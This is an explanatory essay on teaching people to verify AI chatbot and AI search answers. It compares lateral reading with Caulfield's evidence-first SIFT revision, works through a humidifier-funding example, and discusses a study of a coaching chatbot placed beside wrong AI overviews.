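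Wineburg and Ziv want students to check a chatbot's answers by searching elsewhere, because the text itself gives few clues to its accuracy. They also warn that schools, which taught students outdated ways of spotting bad information on websites, could make the same mistake with AI.

Laflen tried the approach in a technical writing class. Her students asked ChatGPT to define terms about electronic waste, then compared each definition with three to five others online. Most of the definitions were accurate. One student, who had not known either term, found that ChatGPT's definition of "end of use" was a better fit for "end of life". The exercise shows that a beginner can catch an error this way, but Laflen had no comparison group and does not report how many errors the students missed.

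All these lessons mainly teach corroboration, or checking claims against other sources. That makes sense for a chatbot answer without links, because it has no cited publishers to investigate. But students who learn only to look for other pages about humidifiers and colds may never look up a cited publisher such as the Home Air Council.

No published trial appears to have tested whether lateral reading lessons help people judge AI answers based on web searches. The trials described above used websites, social media posts, photographs and videos. Laflen's class came closer, but her students did not ask ChatGPT for sources. The lessons would probably help somewhat, since people can search for a publisher the same way wherever they found the link. Getting people to start checking may be harder than teaching them how, because a strange website can prompt suspicion, but an assistant presents an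 unfamiliar publisher's claim in the same fluent text as everything else.

### Caulfield's case for starting with the evidence

Caulfield has since changed his approach. Caulfield, in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, a 2026 draft, keeps the letters of SIFT but moves most source checking to a later stage:

- Stop and get the claim into the assistant, without worrying about the wording.
- Investigate the evidence by asking follow-up questions about it.
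- Find better sources by requesting the kind that suits the task and asking about any unfamiliar ones.
- Track it down by opening the cited pages and checking that the assistant has represented them accurately.

Caulfield's main reason is that claims now often reach people without a publisher attached. Social platforms demote posts with links, many news sites charge for access, and short videos rarely give sources. His team examined three days of Twitter posts about the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. Posts from six major news organizations received 112 million views, while posts from seven popular accounts with no presence outside Twitter received 1.6 billion. He compares investigating the person who shared such a claim to fact-checking a mail carrier about a letter's contents.

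This reason applies less to a cited AI answer, which usually links to identifiable publishers. But Caulfield also expects people to find most of their links through AI soon, so he would rather teach them to get better links from the assistant than to check every link it gives. An assistant can also summarize what people have said about a claim before the reader has chosen any sources, so it is practical to ask about the claim first.

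*What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* bases the second step on more than a thousand tests of Google's AI Mode, whose answers Caulfield scored with an automatic grader he built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer on average, even a question as general as what a person should know about the issue. He found that questions about the evidence were the most useful for what he teaches.

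Caulfield demonstrates this with a social media post suggesting that Bowlero, a company that owns bowling alleys, was driving out bowling leagues. He pasted the text into AI Mode and ignored the first answer, which largely restated the post. He then asked for the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play.

The second answer gave both sides. It included the claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, compared with about $50,000 from a league over a 36-week season. Many of its citations were to Reddit. Caulfield was only curious, so he did not trace the figures, but he recommends doing so before sharing or relying on a claim.

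The tests are a reason to try evidence questions, but they assessed only the AI's answers, not how readers responded to them. Caulfield gives no scores, and nobody else has checked his grader. A fuller answer could also make people more confident without making them more careful. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers at least as often as people who saw only the answer. Caulfield calls his proposal a draft and says he lacks the resources to test it in classrooms.

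Google funded some of the work behind Caulfield's draft. In the summer of 2025, he helped the company extend Super Searchers, its search training program, to AI Mode. He denies that the funding influenced his views. The Digital Inquiry Group also has a corporate partner. In an interview with Hess, *The High-Speed Connection between Digital Literacy and Civic Engagement*, Wineburg describes working with Microsoft on Search Coach, a tool that introduces students to lateral reading. A method that begins inside an AI assistant suits a company that makes one, so independent trials would be especially useful.

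Some teachers worry that Caulfield's order leaves sources unchecked. A community college instructor who planned to use the method commented on his post that confirming each source's reliability still felt necessary. A reference librarian tried an example in three chatbots, two of which gave no sources, and concluded that people should check an AI answer outside the AI.

Caulfield, too, wants students to leave the assistant and read its sources. In one of his classes, students ask AI Mode about a report that chocolate improves memory. They follow its link to a news article and from there to the original paper, whose highlights mention flavanols, a group of plant compounds, but not chocolate. They then ask the assistant for a table of evidence and rebuttals, and discuss which points seem convincing.

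One objection is that the assistant does the students' thinking for them. Caulfield replies that beginners could not come up with these questions themselves but can investigate them once they see them. Nobody has measured whether students later learn to ask such questions without help. This is worth measuring because people in the MIT study judged news less accurately on their own after four weeks of help from a chatbot.

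Caulfield and Wineburg wrote a book together, *Verified*, and sent the final pages to the publisher a week before ChatGPT appeared. Both want readers to look beyond the assistant eventually, but they disagree about whether readers should let it gather the first round of evidence. ASCD's *Reading in an Age of Dynamic Texts*, a guide for teachers, combines the two approaches by recommending practicing dialogue with the AI and then verifying its claims elsewhere.

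### The humidifier answer checked both ways

A reader who starts with the publisher searches for the Home Air Council and learns within a minute or two that humidifier manufacturers fund it. That is a good reason to distrust the page, but the reader still has to search separately to find out whether humidifiers prevent colds.

A reader who follows Caulfield's draft stays in the assistant and asks, "What is the evidence for and against humidifiers preventing colds?" A good reply would cite the public health agency and the review of clinical trials, neither of which found a clear effect. The reader would then have a better answer to the original question but would have learned nothing about the council.

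A poor reply might list the council's 40 percent under "for" and the review of trials under "against," as though they deserved equal weight. Asking for both sides could encourage this, because the assistant has to find something for each. The reader would need Caulfield's third step, asking about unfamiliar sources, to discover the problem, so someone who stopped after the second step, as he says people may do with low-stakes questions, would miss it.

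Asking about the evidence is probably quicker when good independent research exists. Starting with the publisher helps more when most of the available pages repeat a figure from one group with a stake in the issue, since the assistant's summary may repeat it too.

### Asking the assistant to investigate the publisher

Caulfield's third step lets readers delegate lateral reading to the assistant. They can ask it who funds the Home Air Council instead of searching for the council themselves. The assistant might find the trade magazine's report and link to it, or it might rely on the council's "About" page and describe the council as an independent nonprofit. A person looking at search results could at least see which pages belonged to the council.

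The main objection is that the reader now has two generated answers to trust instead of one. Like the first, the second can misreport its sources or leave out important ones, especially if both come from the same assistant.

Having an AI assistant check publishers could still be better than not checking at all. Suppose 20 of 100 unfamiliar publishers have a hidden financial interest, and an assistant detects 12 of them but wrongly raises doubts about four of the other 80. It reports no problem with the remaining 84, eight of which have a hidden interest. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a hidden interest from 20 percent to about 10 percent. That is useful, but a reader who treats a clean report as proof of independence will trust about one in ten of those publishers too much.

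Caulfield has built Deep Background, a fact-checking prompt thousands of words long. He has also used a language model to check 50 claims in a report over a long weekend. Nobody has published error rates for either method. Caulfield says the weekend experiment worked but does not say how many mistakes the model made.

Bink and colleagues placed a coaching chatbot beside search results. It drew on lateral reading, SIFT and click restraint, but it did not investigate publishers for people and would not answer the medical question. It could see only what people typed to it, not what they searched for or clicked.

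| | Ordinary results | With a wrong AI overview | With a wrong overview and the coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

Bink and colleagues suggest that the coach may have reduced the harm from the wrong overview, because the coached group did not do significantly worse than people with ordinary results. The evidence is thin. The coached group still scored nearly 14 points lower, and the gap missed significance only because the researchers had set a strict threshold to account for testing several hypotheses. The coached group scored nine points higher than people who saw the overview alone, but with 81 people in one group and 92 in the other, chance could easily explain that difference.

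The coach also seems to have replaced some of the checking it was meant to encourage. Of the 92 people who had it, 89 used it, nearly all of them before searching. Their conversations with it averaged about three minutes. Across all three groups, 62 percent of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40 percent of those who didn't. The coach didn't get more people to open a result, though opening one may not have caused the better answers.

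Several participants said the coach made them think, including one who said it "made me question myself, which was good." Others found its questions tedious. Many expected the coach to answer directly, and some wanted to hand the whole task over to it. One asked for a version that would "carry out the searches and report back to me." Another suggested showing a trust rating when users hovered over a link.

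Both ideas would take less effort than lateral reading, but with a rating alone, readers would have to trust another judgment they had not checked. It might be more useful to show readers that humidifier manufacturers fund the Home Air Council, with a link to the trade magazine's report. Readers could then confirm the funding by opening one page that the council did not write. People rarely open the links they already have, so a trial would need to record whether they opened this one.
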